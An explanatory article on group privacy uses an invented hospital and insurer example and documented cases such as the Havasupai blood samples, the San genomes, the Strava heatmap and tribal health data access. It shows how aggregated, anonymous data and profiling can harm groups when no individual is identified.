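# Group privacy: how aggregated data and profiling can wrong groups when no individual is identified

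## What is group privacy, and how does it differ from individual privacy?

Group privacy is the interest or right that a group is claimed to have in what others learn about it and how they use that knowledge. Individual privacy concerns facts about one person, such as a diagnosis or a salary, while group privacy concerns facts about many people at once. Its defenders hold that someone can wrong a group by learning or using such facts, even without finding out who its members are. The idea is older than modern data analysis, and philosophers and lawyers still disagree about whether "privacy" is the right word for it.

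An invented case shows what the defenders have in mind. A hospital releases the records of 10,000 patients for research, with nothing in them that would let anyone work out who a patient is. Each record notes whether the patient belongs to a certain group, G, and whether the patient has a certain condition. Anyone who counts the records gets this:

| | Patients | With the condition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
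| Group G | 2,000 | 600 | 30% |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 800 | 10% |
| All patients | 10,000 | 1,400 | 14% |

An insurer counts the records and raises its prices for everyone in group G. It doesn't know whose records they are. It only needs to know which of its customers belong to G, and it can find that out from an application form.

Everyone in G faces the higher price, although nobody identified any individual. That includes the 1,400 of G's 2,000 patients who don't have the condition, and people in G who have never been to the hospital. The 800 patients outside G who do have the condition, more than half of all the cases, keep the old price. The insurer is also assuming that hospital patients resemble its customers, which may well be wrong, since people in hospital tend to be sicker than people who aren't.

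### Personal, de-identified, anonymous and aggregate data

Most privacy rules depend on whether someone can trace data back to a person, so the terms for different kinds of data matter.

In EU law, *personal data* means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The hospital's own files are personal data. So is a file with patient numbers instead of names, as long as the hospital keeps the list matching the numbers to names.

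*De-identified data* are records with names and other identifiers removed. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, describes the purpose as legal rather than technical, because the law regulates data that identify a person. Removing names may not be enough, because a date of birth, a postcode and an admission date can together fit just one patient, and a neighbour who knows all three can then find the diagnosis in the data. The EDPB (2026), the board of European data protection authorities, warns in its draft guidelines on anonymisation that re-identification is more likely to succeed when data are detailed and have one record per person.

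Data are *anonymous* when nobody can link the records to a person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. The example assumes that the hospital managed this. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and not for another. A hospital that still has the original files might be able to match a record to a patient when the insurer can't.

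*Aggregate data* are counts, averages or other summaries over many people, like the table above. They are usually anonymous, but a table with the line "patients over 100 in this village: 1" identifies someone. Aggregation would not have helped in the hospital case, because the insurer needed only the table and none of the individual records.

The 30% figure is a *group profile*, a statistical description of people who share certain features. Someone can use it to predict something about anyone who has those features, or to act on them. It is also a *non-distributive profile*, which is true of the group as a whole but false of many of its members. In G, 600 patients have the condition and 1,400 don't. By contrast, if "the people on this street live within a mile of the hospital" is true of the street, it is true of each resident. The Dutch ethicist Anton Vedder drew early attention to this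 feature of profiles in *Privatization, Information Technology and Privacy* (1997), with the example of a group in which 10% of people use sedatives. That figure describes people as members of the group, but it doesn't show whether any particular member uses sedatives.

### Why the usual protections miss the example

The first obstacle is identifiability. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, applies to personal data, and SKW Schwarz's *Guidelines on the Anonymisation of Personal Data* (2026) cites the recital that excludes anonymous information from the law's principles. The hospital's release and the table are therefore both excluded. The regulators' 2026 draft takes the same approach. Under the draft, as quoted in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026), an inference is "specific" if it relates to "a single identified or identifiable individual".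 "People in G are three times as likely to have the condition" relates to no single individual. The law does cover the personal data the insurer holds about its own customers, but the harmful statistic about G came from outside that data.

Consent doesn't solve the problem either. If the hospital had asked every patient for permission, each could have agreed only to the use of his or her own record, and people in G who had never been patients would have had no say. Refusing wouldn't have helped much. If 200 of the 600 G patients with the condition had withheld their records, the insurer would have counted 400 cases among 1,800 patients, or 22%, still more than twice the rate for everyone else. The 200 who refused would pay the higher price too. As Vedder pointed out, opting out makes the profile less reliable, and the person who opted out is still judged by it.

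That leaves individual control, people's rights to see data about themselves, correct errors or object to how the data are used. A customer in G who asked the hospital for her data would get her own file, or nothing. She would find no mistake to correct, since the 30% is an accurate count. She would also have to know where to look, and Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017), in their edited volume *Group Privacy*, observe that the number of databases makes it hard for anyone to keep track of where their data might be in use. Linnet Taylor's chapter in the volume adds that when misuse happens at the level of the group, the individuals are still anonymous, so nobody is obliged to tell them about it.

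None of this settles whether the insurer has wronged anyone. Smokers pay more for life insurance in many countries, and it isn't obvious that anybody has invaded their privacy.

### Shared confidence and inferential privacy

Part of the difficulty is that the phrase "group privacy" covers two quite different things, which philosophers explicitly pulled apart in 2020.

One form of group privacy is *shared confidence*, information that people in a group know and keep from outsiders. The classic example is the "right to huddle", which the American legal scholar Edward Bloustein wrote about in 1978 and Helm (2016) recounts in *Group Privacy in Times of Big Data*. In American football, a team huddles between plays to hear what it will do next. Everyone in the huddle knows the plan, which stops being useful if the other team hears it. Television viewers can listen in without doing any harm, as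 long as nothing reaches the opponents in time. A group may therefore need to keep information from everyone else or only from a few particular people.

The privacy of a shared confidence is more than the sum of each person's individual privacy. When four people in a support group describe their illnesses to each other, each gives up some individual privacy to the other three. In return, the four share facts that nobody else knows. Any one of them can end this shared privacy for everyone by telling an outsider.

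The other sense is *inferential privacy*, the extent to which others can't infer sensitive facts about a person or a group from the available data. Sensitive facts are roughly those that most people in a given society wouldn't want widely known. The hospital's numbers show how inferential privacy can shrink. If the insurer had known only the overall rate, it would have put any one patient's chance of having the condition at 14%. After the release, it would put the chance at 30% for a patient in G and 10% for any other patient. So a patient in G has lost a little inferential privacy. G as a group has lost far more, because the insurer now knows exactly how many of its 2,000 patients have the condition, but can still only guess whether any one of them does.

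Nobody in the hospital story broke a confidence. Quite possibly no member of G knew the 30% figure before the insurer calculated it, and people can't keep a fact among themselves if none of them knows it. A leak from the huddle does break a confidence, and it takes only one talkative player and no statistics. Worries about large datasets are nearly always about inferential privacy, but the everyday examples that make group privacy sound plausible (the family home, the private funeral) are mostly examples of shared confidence.

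### Organised and unorganised groups

An *organised group* consists of people with a shared history, common aims or an awareness of themselves as a group, such as a family, a trade union, a congregation or a sports team. An *unorganised group* consists of people who merely share a feature, such as smokers or the residents of a postcode.

Computers now create unorganised groups in great numbers. Advertisers buy access to audiences under labels such as "rollercoaster romantics" and "heavy buyers of pregnancy tests". *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025), which collects these labels, notes that people in such an audience may not even realise the grouping exists. Asgarinia (2024) writes of "clustered groups" in connection with machine learning, in which computers find patterns in data. Some groups last no longer than an evening. Taylor's chapter describes a project in the Dutch city of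 Eindhoven that used scents, lights and colours to influence how people behaved in the nightlife district. It targeted whoever was there at the time.

Groups can be more or less organised, and this can change over time. As described, G is unorganised, because its members have no meeting place or spokesperson and don't even know that an insurer is treating them as a group. If the price rise made the news and some of them founded an association to fight it, G would start to become organised.

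Shared confidence presupposes people who have something to do with one another, but organised groups can lose inferential privacy as easily as unorganised ones. Taylor and colleagues include the case of somebody who searches anonymous data for an ethnic minority or a political network, only to find out where the group is and with no interest in names. This can happen even if the members have kept every secret they had.

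### How the idea developed

The modern definition of privacy included groups early on. Alan Westin, an American scholar of law and politics, defined privacy in his 1967 book *Privacy and Freedom* as "the claim of individuals, groups, or institutions to determine for themselves" how information about them reaches others. Austin (2019), in *Re-Reading Westin*, quotes the full sentence and calls the book foundational to the field. But groups look more like an addition than a starting point, because when Westin (2003) restated the definition in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*, he began with an individual's claim and then added one for "social groups and associations". A group also has to be fairly organised to determine anything for itself, which excludes groups such as smokers.

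The huddle comes from Bloustein's *Individual and Group Privacy*, which followed in 1978. Despite the title, Bloustein didn't think that groups have privacy of their own. He called himself an individualist and saw group privacy as something people have when they associate with others, "rather than an attribute of the group itself". Helm considers this an add-on to individual privacy, too narrow for a time when software does much of the grouping. That seems fair as a description of its scope, since Bloustein was writing about people who choose each other's company, and a statistical category involves no such association to protect.

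The inferential problem was first examined carefully in the Netherlands in the late 1990s, in a case much like the hospital example. The Dutch government was partly privatising the organisations that ran social health insurance for about 60% of the population, and had allowed them to team up with private insurers. Their files held addresses, incomes, family details and records of medical care. Privacy law barred them from using this data for marketing as long as it could be linked to identifiable people, but didn't stop them from turning it into profiles of a postcode, a street or an employer's workforce, including health prospects. Vedder explained that an insurer could use such a profile to send attractive offers to "the residents of this street" if their health prospects looked good, or to turn down applicants from a postcode with poor prospects without giving a reason. It could also sell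 the profile. As far as he knew, no insurer had yet refused people or sold profiles in this way.

Vedder thought existing ideas of individual privacy couldn't capture the problem, because they assume that information still relates to an identifiable person after processing. He thought "collective privacy" didn't fit either, since people in a postcode have no special ties and no way to make decisions together. So he coined the term *categorial privacy*. It concerns information that came from the personal sphere of individuals, is now attached to a group instead of a name, and can hurt the group's members in the same way as if it carried their names. Its purpose is still to protect the individual. Two years later, in *KDD* (short for "knowledge discovery in databases"), Vedder (1999) called the underlying worry the "deindividualization of the person", meaning a tendency to judge and treat people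 by the characteristics of a group instead of their own.

In 2014 Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, argued, as Vedder had declined to, that a group's own privacy can be at stake and that the group can hold a right to it. This would be a *group right in the strong sense*, which the group holds as a whole and its members do not hold individually. Floridi criticized existing law for its "atomistic ontology", the assumption that a group is nothing more than its separate members, so that protecting each member protects the group.

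In the introduction to their 2017 volume, Taylor and colleagues ask whether it is possible to move from "their" privacy to "its" privacy. "Their" privacy is the total of the members' privacy, just as a set of things can be blue because every member is blue. "Its" privacy would exist only at the level of the whole group, just as a set can be heavy although every member is light. On the first view, each person in G separately has the same complaint against the insurer. On the second, G itself has a further complaint.

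The editors argue in the introduction that a group need not exist before someone can invade its privacy, because the choice of a property comes first and determines the group. An inspector who looks for children on a bus finds one group, and an inspector who looks for pensioners finds another among the same passengers. Similarly, whoever profiles people by some feature creates the group by profiling it, and on the editors' view may infringe its privacy in the same act, whether or not the members ever hear of it. Not all the contributors share this view, and they differ even on what sort of group they are discussing. Most do agree on the more modest claim that rules about personal data, individual interests and consent are too narrow and need a supplement.

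Later writers have continued to disagree about what justifies the supplement. Asgarinia appeals to a duty to protect the vulnerable, while *The group right to privacy in the age of AI* (2026) defends rights that belong to the group itself rather than to its members.

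## How can profiling harm people whose own records stay anonymous?

The hospital's patients were only a small part of group G. If G has 50,000 members, 48,000 of them were never in the data, but the insurer charges the higher price to any of them who apply. If the 30% rate holds across the whole group, 15,000 members have the condition and 35,000 don't. The people whose records go into a profile may therefore be a tiny fraction of the people charged more because of it. Profiling normally works this way, even when nobody breaks a rule.

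### From hospital records to a higher price

The hospital first collects records from its patients. These records are personal data, and patients have rights over them until the hospital anonymises them. Mühlhoff (2023) points out in *Predictive privacy* that a company can anonymise data straight after collecting them, keep them indefinitely, and only later think of a use for them.

Someone then looks for a pattern. The insurer started with a question, whether people in G have the condition more often, and counted. FIDIS's *Descriptive analysis and inventory of profiling practices*, a report from an EU-funded research network on identity, contrasts this with letting software search the data for things that occur together, which can turn up links nobody suspected. For example, A might occur in 93% of the cases in which B occurs. Profilers can often manage without knowing why, because they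 mainly want to predict. None of this work requires names, so it can all take place outside data protection law.

The pattern becomes a rule when somebody attaches a decision to it, such as "if an applicant belongs to G, charge more". FIDIS gives the example of an insurer that sends no brochure to anyone who lives in a certain postcode or earns less than €5,000 a year, which excludes a person who earns €4,999. If hundreds of features matter, a company may instead train a model, a program that adjusts itself to example records until it predicts well. Even its makers may be unable to explain a particular result. Mühlhoff regards a trained model as a kind of highly aggregated anonymous data, which its owner can sell without much restriction. That is true only if nobody can recover individuals' records from the model.

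Data protection law applies again when the insurer uses the rule on a named applicant, because the insurer has to know whether she belongs to G, and her answer on the application form is personal data. *Why data protection and transparency are not enough* (Vedder, 2018) argues that even a non-distributive profile can become personal data once somebody applies it to a particular person. But a profiler doesn't always need to know who the person is. FIDIS also considers rooms and streets full of sensors, where data about unidentifiable people might be enough to trigger a group profile.

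Finally, the insurer raises the price based on the profile. It may also check the profile against new claims, but this check can mislead. If healthy members of G find the price too high and go elsewhere, the G customers who stay will be sicker on average, and their claims will seem to confirm the profile.

The law therefore covers the hospital's files and the application form, but not the steps between them that produce the 30% figure.

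### An average that may fit nobody

The insurer sells cover against a risk, and it could say that it charges people in G more because their risk is higher. On that account, it isn't treating the 35,000 healthy people as if they were ill.

Whether that is a good reply depends on what the 30% means. Writing for FIDIS, Vedder distinguishes a group in which every member has a 30% chance of something from one in which the average chance is 30%. Only the average is non-distributive, since a particular member's chance may be much higher or lower.

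Suppose the condition comes mostly from working in a certain factory. Of G's 50,000 members, 20,000 have worked there and have a 60% risk, which gives 12,000 cases. The other 30,000 have a 10% risk, which gives 3,000 cases. The average is still 30%, although no member of G has that risk. The 30,000 who never worked at the factory pay more even though their risk is the same as that of people outside G.

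In a 2018 essay, Vedder imagines that people who own both a red Opel Corsa and a Jack Russell terrier turn out to have a high average risk of a fatal disease. Mary owns both, so she is at high risk as a member of the group, though she may be perfectly healthy herself. If the characteristic is non-distributive, she could leave the high-risk group by selling the car. Even if no insurer is involved, she could suffer from reading about the discovery in a journal and realizing that she belongs to the group.

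One remedy is a more accurate profile. If the insurer learned about the factory, it could charge only the 20,000 workers more and spare the other 30,000, but the 8,000 workers without the condition would still pay extra. *The Epistemology of Non-distributive Profiles* emphasises that the profiler and the person differ in their information, interests and perspective, which leaves the person less able to know what is going on, and it denies that errors are the central problem. This seems right about the factory workers. The insurer knows how it sorted them and has a commercial reason to keep quiet, and a more accurate profile wouldn't change either fact. But errors still matter to the people who pay more because of them, so the two explanations are compatible.

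### Why one person's refusal changes almost nothing

As calculated earlier, the insurer would still find a high rate in G if a third of the patients with the condition withheld their records. Refusal on a far larger scale may not help either. Suppose only 200 people in G share their records, they are typical of the group, and 60 of them have the condition. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about six percentage points either way, so the insurer can be fairly confident that the rate in G is between 24% and 36%, well above the 10% for everyone else. The records of 200 volunteers, 0.4% of the group, are therefore enough for the insurer to raise the price for the other 49,800.

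Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, describe a "tyranny of the minority", in which a minority who consent force a choice on the majority. Their example is the American retailer Target, which wanted to know which customers were pregnant. A few had signed up for its baby shower registry. Analysts identified the distinctive purchases these women made, then looked for the same purchases in the records of customers who had told Target nothing about a pregnancy. The case shows how little one person's silence protects her, but it doesn't show harm from anonymous data alone, because Target held records of these customers' shopping.

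Barocas and Nissenbaum explain that refusal loses its value as the people who consent come closer to being a representative sample. Refusal can work, however, if the refusers are unusual. If everyone in G with the condition stayed out of the data, the insurer would find no cases in G. But that would require thousands of strangers to coordinate, and they may not know they have a reason to.

### Ties, similarities and differences

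People also reveal information about each other in ways that don't involve statistical samples. In *Privacy Dependencies*, Barocas and Levy (2020) sort these ways by whether a social tie, a similarity or a difference connects the person who discloses something to the person it affects.

The most familiar cases involve ties between people. A friend passes on a secret, or a police officer's body camera films whoever is standing near the suspect. Investigators identify an unknown person through a relative's genetic profile, or treat a friendship as grounds for extending surveillance to the friend. Natalie Ram discusses these cases in a 2022 review for the online law journal Jotwell and notes that the law mostly does not protect the affected person. Friends and relatives can at least put some pressure on each other.

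The hospital case depends on similarity, and Ram calls insurance a paradigm of this type. An observer judges a person by others who resemble her, who may be the company she keeps, strangers of her age or gender, or strangers who share something less noticeable, such as a pattern of clicks. The 48,000 members of G who were never in the data can't ask 2,000 patients they don't know to be discreet. When the shared feature is obscure, neither group knows they are connected. Barocas and Levy accept that nobody can do without generalisations, but they see problems with both coarse and very fine ones. The insurer's rule for G is coarse. A rule for the factory workers would be fairer to the other 30,000 members, but the workers would then bear the whole cost of a risk that the group used to share.

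Difference, which is less obvious, includes identifying someone by elimination, spotting someone whose behaviour departs from the norm, and treating a person's silence as evidence against them. Suppose the insurer offers the old price to any member of G who provides a clean test result, and 30,000 of the 35,000 people without the condition accept. Of the 20,000 who provide nothing, 15,000 have the condition, so the insurer can now put the chance at 75% for anyone who stayed silent, up from 30%. Each of the 30,000 had a good reason to disclose their result, and disclosed only a fact about themselves.

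The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Discretion among friends may limit what they reveal about each other, but it does little about inferences from strangers' data. When people are exposed by how they differ from others, Barocas and Levy think the best restraint is to limit mass data collection, because those differences show only in comparison with other people's records.

### Predictive privacy

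According to Mühlhoff, predicting personal information about a person or group violates their *predictive privacy* if it is done without their knowledge or against their will and could lead to unequal treatment. Data protection developed in response to two older threats, intruders who steal confidential data and analysts who re-identify people in anonymous datasets. A company making predictions instead compares what it can easily see about a person with the records of many others, which can stay anonymous throughout.

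Mühlhoff pays particular attention to what he calls the "prediction gap", the step from a fact about a population to a bet on one person. Smokers get cancer more often than non-smokers, but treating Alice as a likely cancer patient because she smokes is a bet. Mühlhoff thinks that accuracy doesn't make such a bet legitimate. He also finds the idea of inferential privacy too narrow, since on his reading it covers only logically valid inferences. He has a similar criticism of the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt's call to shift from protecting data to protecting people against the knowledge that profiling produces, because a false prediction isn't knowledge but can still lose someone a job.

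The gap is real, but insurers were making predictions despite it long before computers. Their bets make sense because they roughly even out over thousands of policies, whereas Alice has only one policy, so nothing evens out for her. Mühlhoff grants that bank advisers and recruiters have long made such judgements, but says that the scale is new, because a company can apply a finished model to millions of people at almost no extra cost. Scale is a good reason to worry about who controls such models, which he wants to regulate before they do damage, but a weaker reason to think that every prediction wrongs the person concerned. His definition also covers the higher price of life insurance for smokers, if they object to it. Whether predictions of this kind breach privacy at all is a separate dispute.

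### Proxies

Perhaps the hospital could simply delete group membership from the records before releasing them. Suppose it does, but leaves in each patient's postcode, and most members of G happen to live in the same one:

| | Patients | In group G | With the condition | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One postcode | 2,000 | 1,600 | 520 | 26% |
| Everywhere else | 8,000 | 400 | 880 | 11% |

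The 10,000 patients are the same as before, and so are the rates of the condition, 30% in G and 10% outside it. The insurer can no longer see who is in G, but it can see that the condition is more than twice as common in one postcode, so it raises its prices there. If its customers live where the patients do, the higher prices apply to four-fifths of those in G, who would also have paid more if the hospital had deleted nothing, and to their neighbours who aren't in G.

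The postcode is a *proxy*, a feature that stands in for a missing one. The insurer might not know that G exists. But a company could also use a proxy deliberately, and Vedder warns in the FIDIS report that profilers can hide a sensitive profile behind one that refers only to trivial features. A proxy also lets the insurer avoid asking applicants an awkward question, since it needs their addresses anyway.

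Postcodes are a crude example. Mühlhoff cites a 2013 study by Michal Kosinski and colleagues in which Facebook "likes" predicted sexual orientation, ethnicity, political views and the use of addictive substances, among other things. In *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025), Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan review research on AI in education and hiring. They report that many kinds of behavioural data encode people's demographic and psychological traits, so laws against using those traits directly don't eliminate the harm. Somebody can extract the traits from a model's internal workings, or adapt a model built to predict students' grades so that it predicts the traits instead. A model may also come to rely on such traits without anyone intending it.

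Gajavalli and colleagues also surveyed 400 college and university students about AI that infers personal data to predict who will drop out of a course or who is the best candidate for a job. Many expected stereotyping, discrimination or manipulation if the AI used demographic data or personality traits, but they were much less inclined to call such data inherently private. That fits the hospital case, in which members of G might happily tell anyone they belong to G and still object to the price. The survey measured students' fears, not how often such harms occur.

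A proxy like the postcode at least corresponds to a group that people would recognise. Mittelstadt (2017), in *From individual to group privacy in big data analytics*, examines groups assembled by algorithms, which may not match any category in privacy or anti-discrimination law. An example would be people who own both a red Corsa and a Jack Russell. If a company charged them more, they might never find out, and if they did, they would find it hard to say which kind of discrimination they had suffered.

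### Algorithmic pricing

Online shops can use the same methods to set prices. Li (2025), in *Regulating Online Algorithmic Pricing*, distinguishes two ways. A shop can track a particular customer through cookies or an IP address and charge what it thinks that customer will pay. This uses personal data, so the GDPR applies. Or the shop can set a price for a type of visitor, based on inferred interests or status, without using anything that identifies the person. Li calls this "affinity-based" pricing and argues that it will probably escape the GDPR in practice, because the data may count as anonymous.

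Li acknowledges that European authorities disagree about when an inference counts as personal data. Vedder holds that a profile can become personal data when a shop applies it to a particular person. The answer may depend largely on whether the shop can tell one visitor from another.

Pricing can also affect a group that nobody had in mind. According to 2012 press reports, the website of the office-supplies chain Staples often showed lower prices to customers who seemed to be within about 20 miles of a competitor's shop. This makes commercial sense and has nothing to do with who the customers are. But if members of G mostly lived far from any competitor, they would pay more as a group. Location data are personal data on Li's account, so EU law would apply to a scheme like this one, but only customer by customer, and no single customer would see the pattern.

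Li's company examples run only from 2000 to 2019, so they provide little evidence of how common affinity-based pricing is today. The practice can also help some buyers, since shops can use it to offer discounts to people who couldn't otherwise afford a product. The UK's Office of Fair Trading could not conclude whether personalised pricing online generally harms or benefits consumers. Even if it benefits them on average, the same group could still lose out every time.

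### Who can complain?

A patient whose hospital misuses her file knows whom to complain to and can point to her own data. Both are harder for a member of G. Writing about the EU directive that preceded the GDPR, FIDIS noted that once data are anonymous, people may lose access to the group profiles that concern them and control over how others create those profiles. The patients whose records produced the 30% figure have no claim over it because it no longer relates to any of them.

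Giving individuals more control wouldn't obviously solve this. Vedder observes that when some people opt out or change their data, the profile changes for everyone else in the group, so he doubts that control should rest with those individuals alone. The group can't easily exercise that control collectively either, because often only the profiler can tell who is in it.

| | Individual data protection | Group profiling |
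|---|---|---|
| Whose data? | The patient's own | Records of 2,000 members of G, and of patients outside it for comparison |
| Who is affected? | The patient | Anyone in G who applies, including the 48,000 who were never in the data |
| What does consent achieve? | By refusing, a patient can often stop a use of her own record | By refusing, a patient removes one record, and the price stays the same |
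| Who can complain? | The patient, about her own file | An applicant, about her own form; nobody, on G's behalf, about the 30% figure |

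## What harm from group-level data has been documented?

Most of the best-known cases come from genetic research on indigenous peoples, and one comes from a fitness app. None involves an insurer raising prices for a group. The cases tend to mix several complaints. People may object that researchers drew a conclusion about them, that nobody asked permission, that somebody published the result, or that data collected for one purpose was later used for another. Only some of these complaints would disappear if every individual had agreed to everything.

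### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a tribe who live in the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In 1989, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities*, members approached John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, because diabetes was becoming more common among them. Martin brought in the geneticist Therese Markow, since researchers had already found a genetic link to diabetes in another tribe. *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty* (Kabata, 2024) reports that the tribal council approved the diabetes research in May 1990. The researchers took blood from about 100 people the next month and from about 130 between 1991 and 1994, though other accounts put the total at around 400. They found no genetic link to diabetes and dropped that work in 1991 without telling the tribe.

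But they kept the blood. Researchers at the university used it to study schizophrenia and inbreeding, and gave DNA to colleagues elsewhere who were studying ancient migration and kidney disease. The tribe found out in 2003, when Carletta Tilousi, one of the donors, went to a dissertation presentation and learned how her sample had been used. An investigation that the university and the tribe agreed to then traced 23 publications to the samples, only eight of which were about diabetes.

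The tribe banned the university's employees from its land. In 2004, 52 donors and the tribe itself filed separate lawsuits against the researchers and the Arizona Board of Regents, which governs the state's public universities. A trial court rejected both suits because it thought the plaintiffs hadn't followed the rules for notifying public bodies of a claim. The state's court of appeals reversed that decision in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (Johnsen, 2008), but on the same procedural question. No court ever ruled on whether anyone had misused the blood. Mello and Wolf (2010) report in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the university agreed on April 20, 2010, to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe. The tribe had asked for $60 million. The settlement also returned the remaining blood to the tribe and set up a five-year joint project on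 education, health and economic development.

The scope of the donors' consent is still disputed. The consent form was for a study of "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", which is broad enough to include schizophrenia. *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans* adds that the university's ethics board had approved research on both schizophrenia and diabetes, although participants said that nobody had made this clear to them. According to Kabata, the researchers spoke to the donors only about diabetes. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* explains that blood has a spiritual significance for the Havasupai, who gave it in the hope of a cure. Markow denied any wrongdoing. The form's wording gives the researchers some defence of the schizophrenia study, but it doesn't seem to cover research on ancient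 migration, which isn't a disorder.

The lawsuits mostly concerned this later use of the blood without consent, which any donor could complain about individually. But the Havasupai also objected to what the researchers had published. The work on migration contradicted the tribe's account of its own history, they found the work on inbreeding demeaning, and mental illness carried a heavy stigma among them.

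Even if every donor had signed a form listing each study in advance, a member of the tribe who had never given blood would still have had to live with the published claims about her people's origins and inbreeding. Removing donors' names from the samples wouldn't have helped her either, as long as the tubes were still labeled "Havasupai". *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* makes the same point about research samples in general. US rules on human subjects did not apply to samples without personal identifiers, but people can still suffer stigma if their group's name stays attached. This part of the Havasupai complaint concerns inferential privacy, and it is the part that individual consent could not have resolved.

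Kabata also describes a Canadian case in which the later use was more clearly the problem. In 1985 a researcher from the University of British Columbia collected 833 vials of blood from the Nuu-chah-nulth to look for a genetic cause of arthritis. The donors and their leaders all signed consent forms for that study. The researcher found no such cause, took the blood to new jobs in Utah and then Oxford, and let others use it to study population genetics and viruses linked to intravenous drug use. The Nuu-chah-nulth learned of this in 2000, after an article on genetic ancestry appeared, and they got the blood back in 2004. Because the forms were for arthritis research, the other studies went beyond what people had agreed to, whatever they found.

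### The San genomes

The San are indigenous peoples who live in several countries in southern Africa. In February 2010, researchers from three universities in the United States, South Africa and Australia published the complete genome of one San person from Namibia, along with partial sequences from three others. They wanted to compare the DNA of hunter-gatherers with that of a Bantu South African, whose genome they also sequenced. The four San participants were over 80 and couldn't read or write, so they gave their consent aloud on video. The universities' ethics boards and the Namibian health ministry had approved the work.

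San organisations objected anyway. One of them, the regional body WIMSA, asked the researchers how they had obtained consent, got no reply, and took its complaint to the journal *Nature*. The San leaders said the researchers should have asked them as well as the four participants. They considered terms such as "bushmen" and "hunter-gatherer" demeaning. They also said the published conclusions went well beyond the genetic results, demeaned the San and breached their privacy. The researchers answered that the participants had chosen terms such as "bushmen" themselves and didn't find them insulting.

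Other scholars disagree about who was right, and Kabata calls the literature inconclusive. McInnes thought the study met the ethical requirements for research with indigenous people. Botes pointed out that the researchers sought consent in English, which the participants didn't understand, and argued that the South African San Council should have given its consent too. But Botes also found that San people in South Africa make their own decisions without consulting the council. The council's work doesn't extend to Namibia, where the four participants lived, so it's not at all clear whose permission was missing.

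The complaint about publication doesn't depend on settling this. Four people's DNA had come to represent all San, and the participants' agreement to the word "bushmen" could hardly count as agreement from everyone else the word described. This harmed the group's dignity and standing, and such harm is real but difficult to measure. Nobody paid compensation. San leaders instead worked with lawyers and ethicists on a code of research ethics, published in 2017.

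### The Strava heatmap

The Strava case comes closest to harm from purely aggregate data. Strava is an app for recording runs and bicycle rides. In November 2017, the company published a world map of where its users exercised. Metzger, Suh and colleagues report in *What Can Fitness Apps Teach Us About Group Privacy?* that the map combined one billion activities from 2015 to 2017. It showed no names or individual journeys.

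The next year Nathan Ruser, a 20-year-old Australian student, noticed that it did show military bases. The press soon reported that it revealed likely exercise routes of American soldiers in Syria, Yemen, Niger, Afghanistan and Djibouti. Ruser said that it also showed Russian and Turkish bases and possible patrol routes. Presumably the soldiers stood out because hardly anyone else nearby used the app. In a large city, their runs would have been hard to distinguish from everyone else's.

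The harm here came from publishing the map. The soldiers had recorded their own runs, and once the map was online, finding a base took no statistical skill. A soldier who had switched off the app would have gained very little, because a few colleagues' runs were enough to outline the base.

Both senses of group privacy apply to a secret base. Its location is a secret its members share, and Strava's map let outsiders infer it without being told. As Metzger and colleagues point out, this endangers both the base and each soldier on it, including those who never used Strava. Nobody seems to have traced an attack to the map, but the US military took the danger seriously enough to forbid troops and civilian staff to use location features on their devices in operational areas, even on their own phones.

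### When withholding data does the harm

Schmit, O'Connell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dying in Darkness* that letting outsiders learn less about groups, a natural response to these cases, has led to deaths among American Indians and Alaska Natives. Tribes in the United States are sovereign nations responsible for their own public health. Twelve Tribal Epidemiology Centers monitor disease for about 574 of them, and federal law recognises the centres as public health authorities. Yet state and federal agencies often refuse to give the centres data, take months to provide it, or first remove much of what makes it useful.

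Some of this results from ordinary privacy measures. Agencies commonly hide small numbers in tables so that nobody can identify a person from them. For example, if 40 of a county's 40,000 non-native residents and four of its 400 tribal members had an infection, an agency that hides every count below ten would release the 40 and hide the four. Readers of the table could not see that the rate among tribal members was 1%, ten times the rate among their neighbours. Native populations are small in most places, so the rule hides their cases more often than other people's.

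Some agencies also remove everyone who isn't native before they share data with a tribe. The tribe then can't compare its rate with that of non-native people or trace infections that pass between the two groups. The filtering is also slow, because health records rarely say who belongs to a tribe. When agencies remove names, health workers can't warn an infected person's contacts because they don't know who is infected.

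Some obstacles have nothing to do with privacy. Montana's law lists the public bodies that may receive certain health data and leaves out the tribes. A government audit in 2022 found that the Indian Health Service, a federal agency, made the centres file freedom-of-information requests like any member of the public. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 15 states showed no American Indian or Alaska Native cases on their public dashboards.

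Schmit and colleagues' main example is syphilis, which doctors can easily cure but which can kill newborn babies. Between 2019 and 2022 the rate among American Indians and Alaska Natives in South Dakota rose by 6,821%, to more than 35 times the national rate. In March 2023 the region's tribal leaders had their epidemiology centre ask the CDC, the federal disease control agency, for help. The last state health department to supply data did not do so until November, months after the CDC's team had arrived, and its data did not include names. The team reported in January 2024. In the ten months between the request and the report, doctors in South Dakota found syphilis in 46 infants, 41 of whom were American Indian or Alaska Native.

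In March 2024, South Dakota signed an agreement that gave the tribes and their centre identifiable data. The CDC returned in April, and local and federal workers treated 62 people for syphilis in eight days, including six who were pregnant.

According to Schmit and colleagues, access to names was the most significant difference between the two visits. Their claim is persuasive about contact tracing, which requires names. It's weaker evidence of how many infections earlier sharing would have prevented, because the first visit was mainly meant to describe the outbreak and the second to find and treat people. Some of the authors work for the region's tribal health board, so they are not neutral in the dispute. Still, even a small part of the delay would matter a great deal to a pregnant woman with a curable infection.

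The same statistic can help or hurt a group, depending on who has it. In the hospital example, the 30% figure let an insurer raise prices, but a clinic could also use it to decide where to offer tests. If the hospital had hidden group membership to protect G, the clinic would have lost that information.

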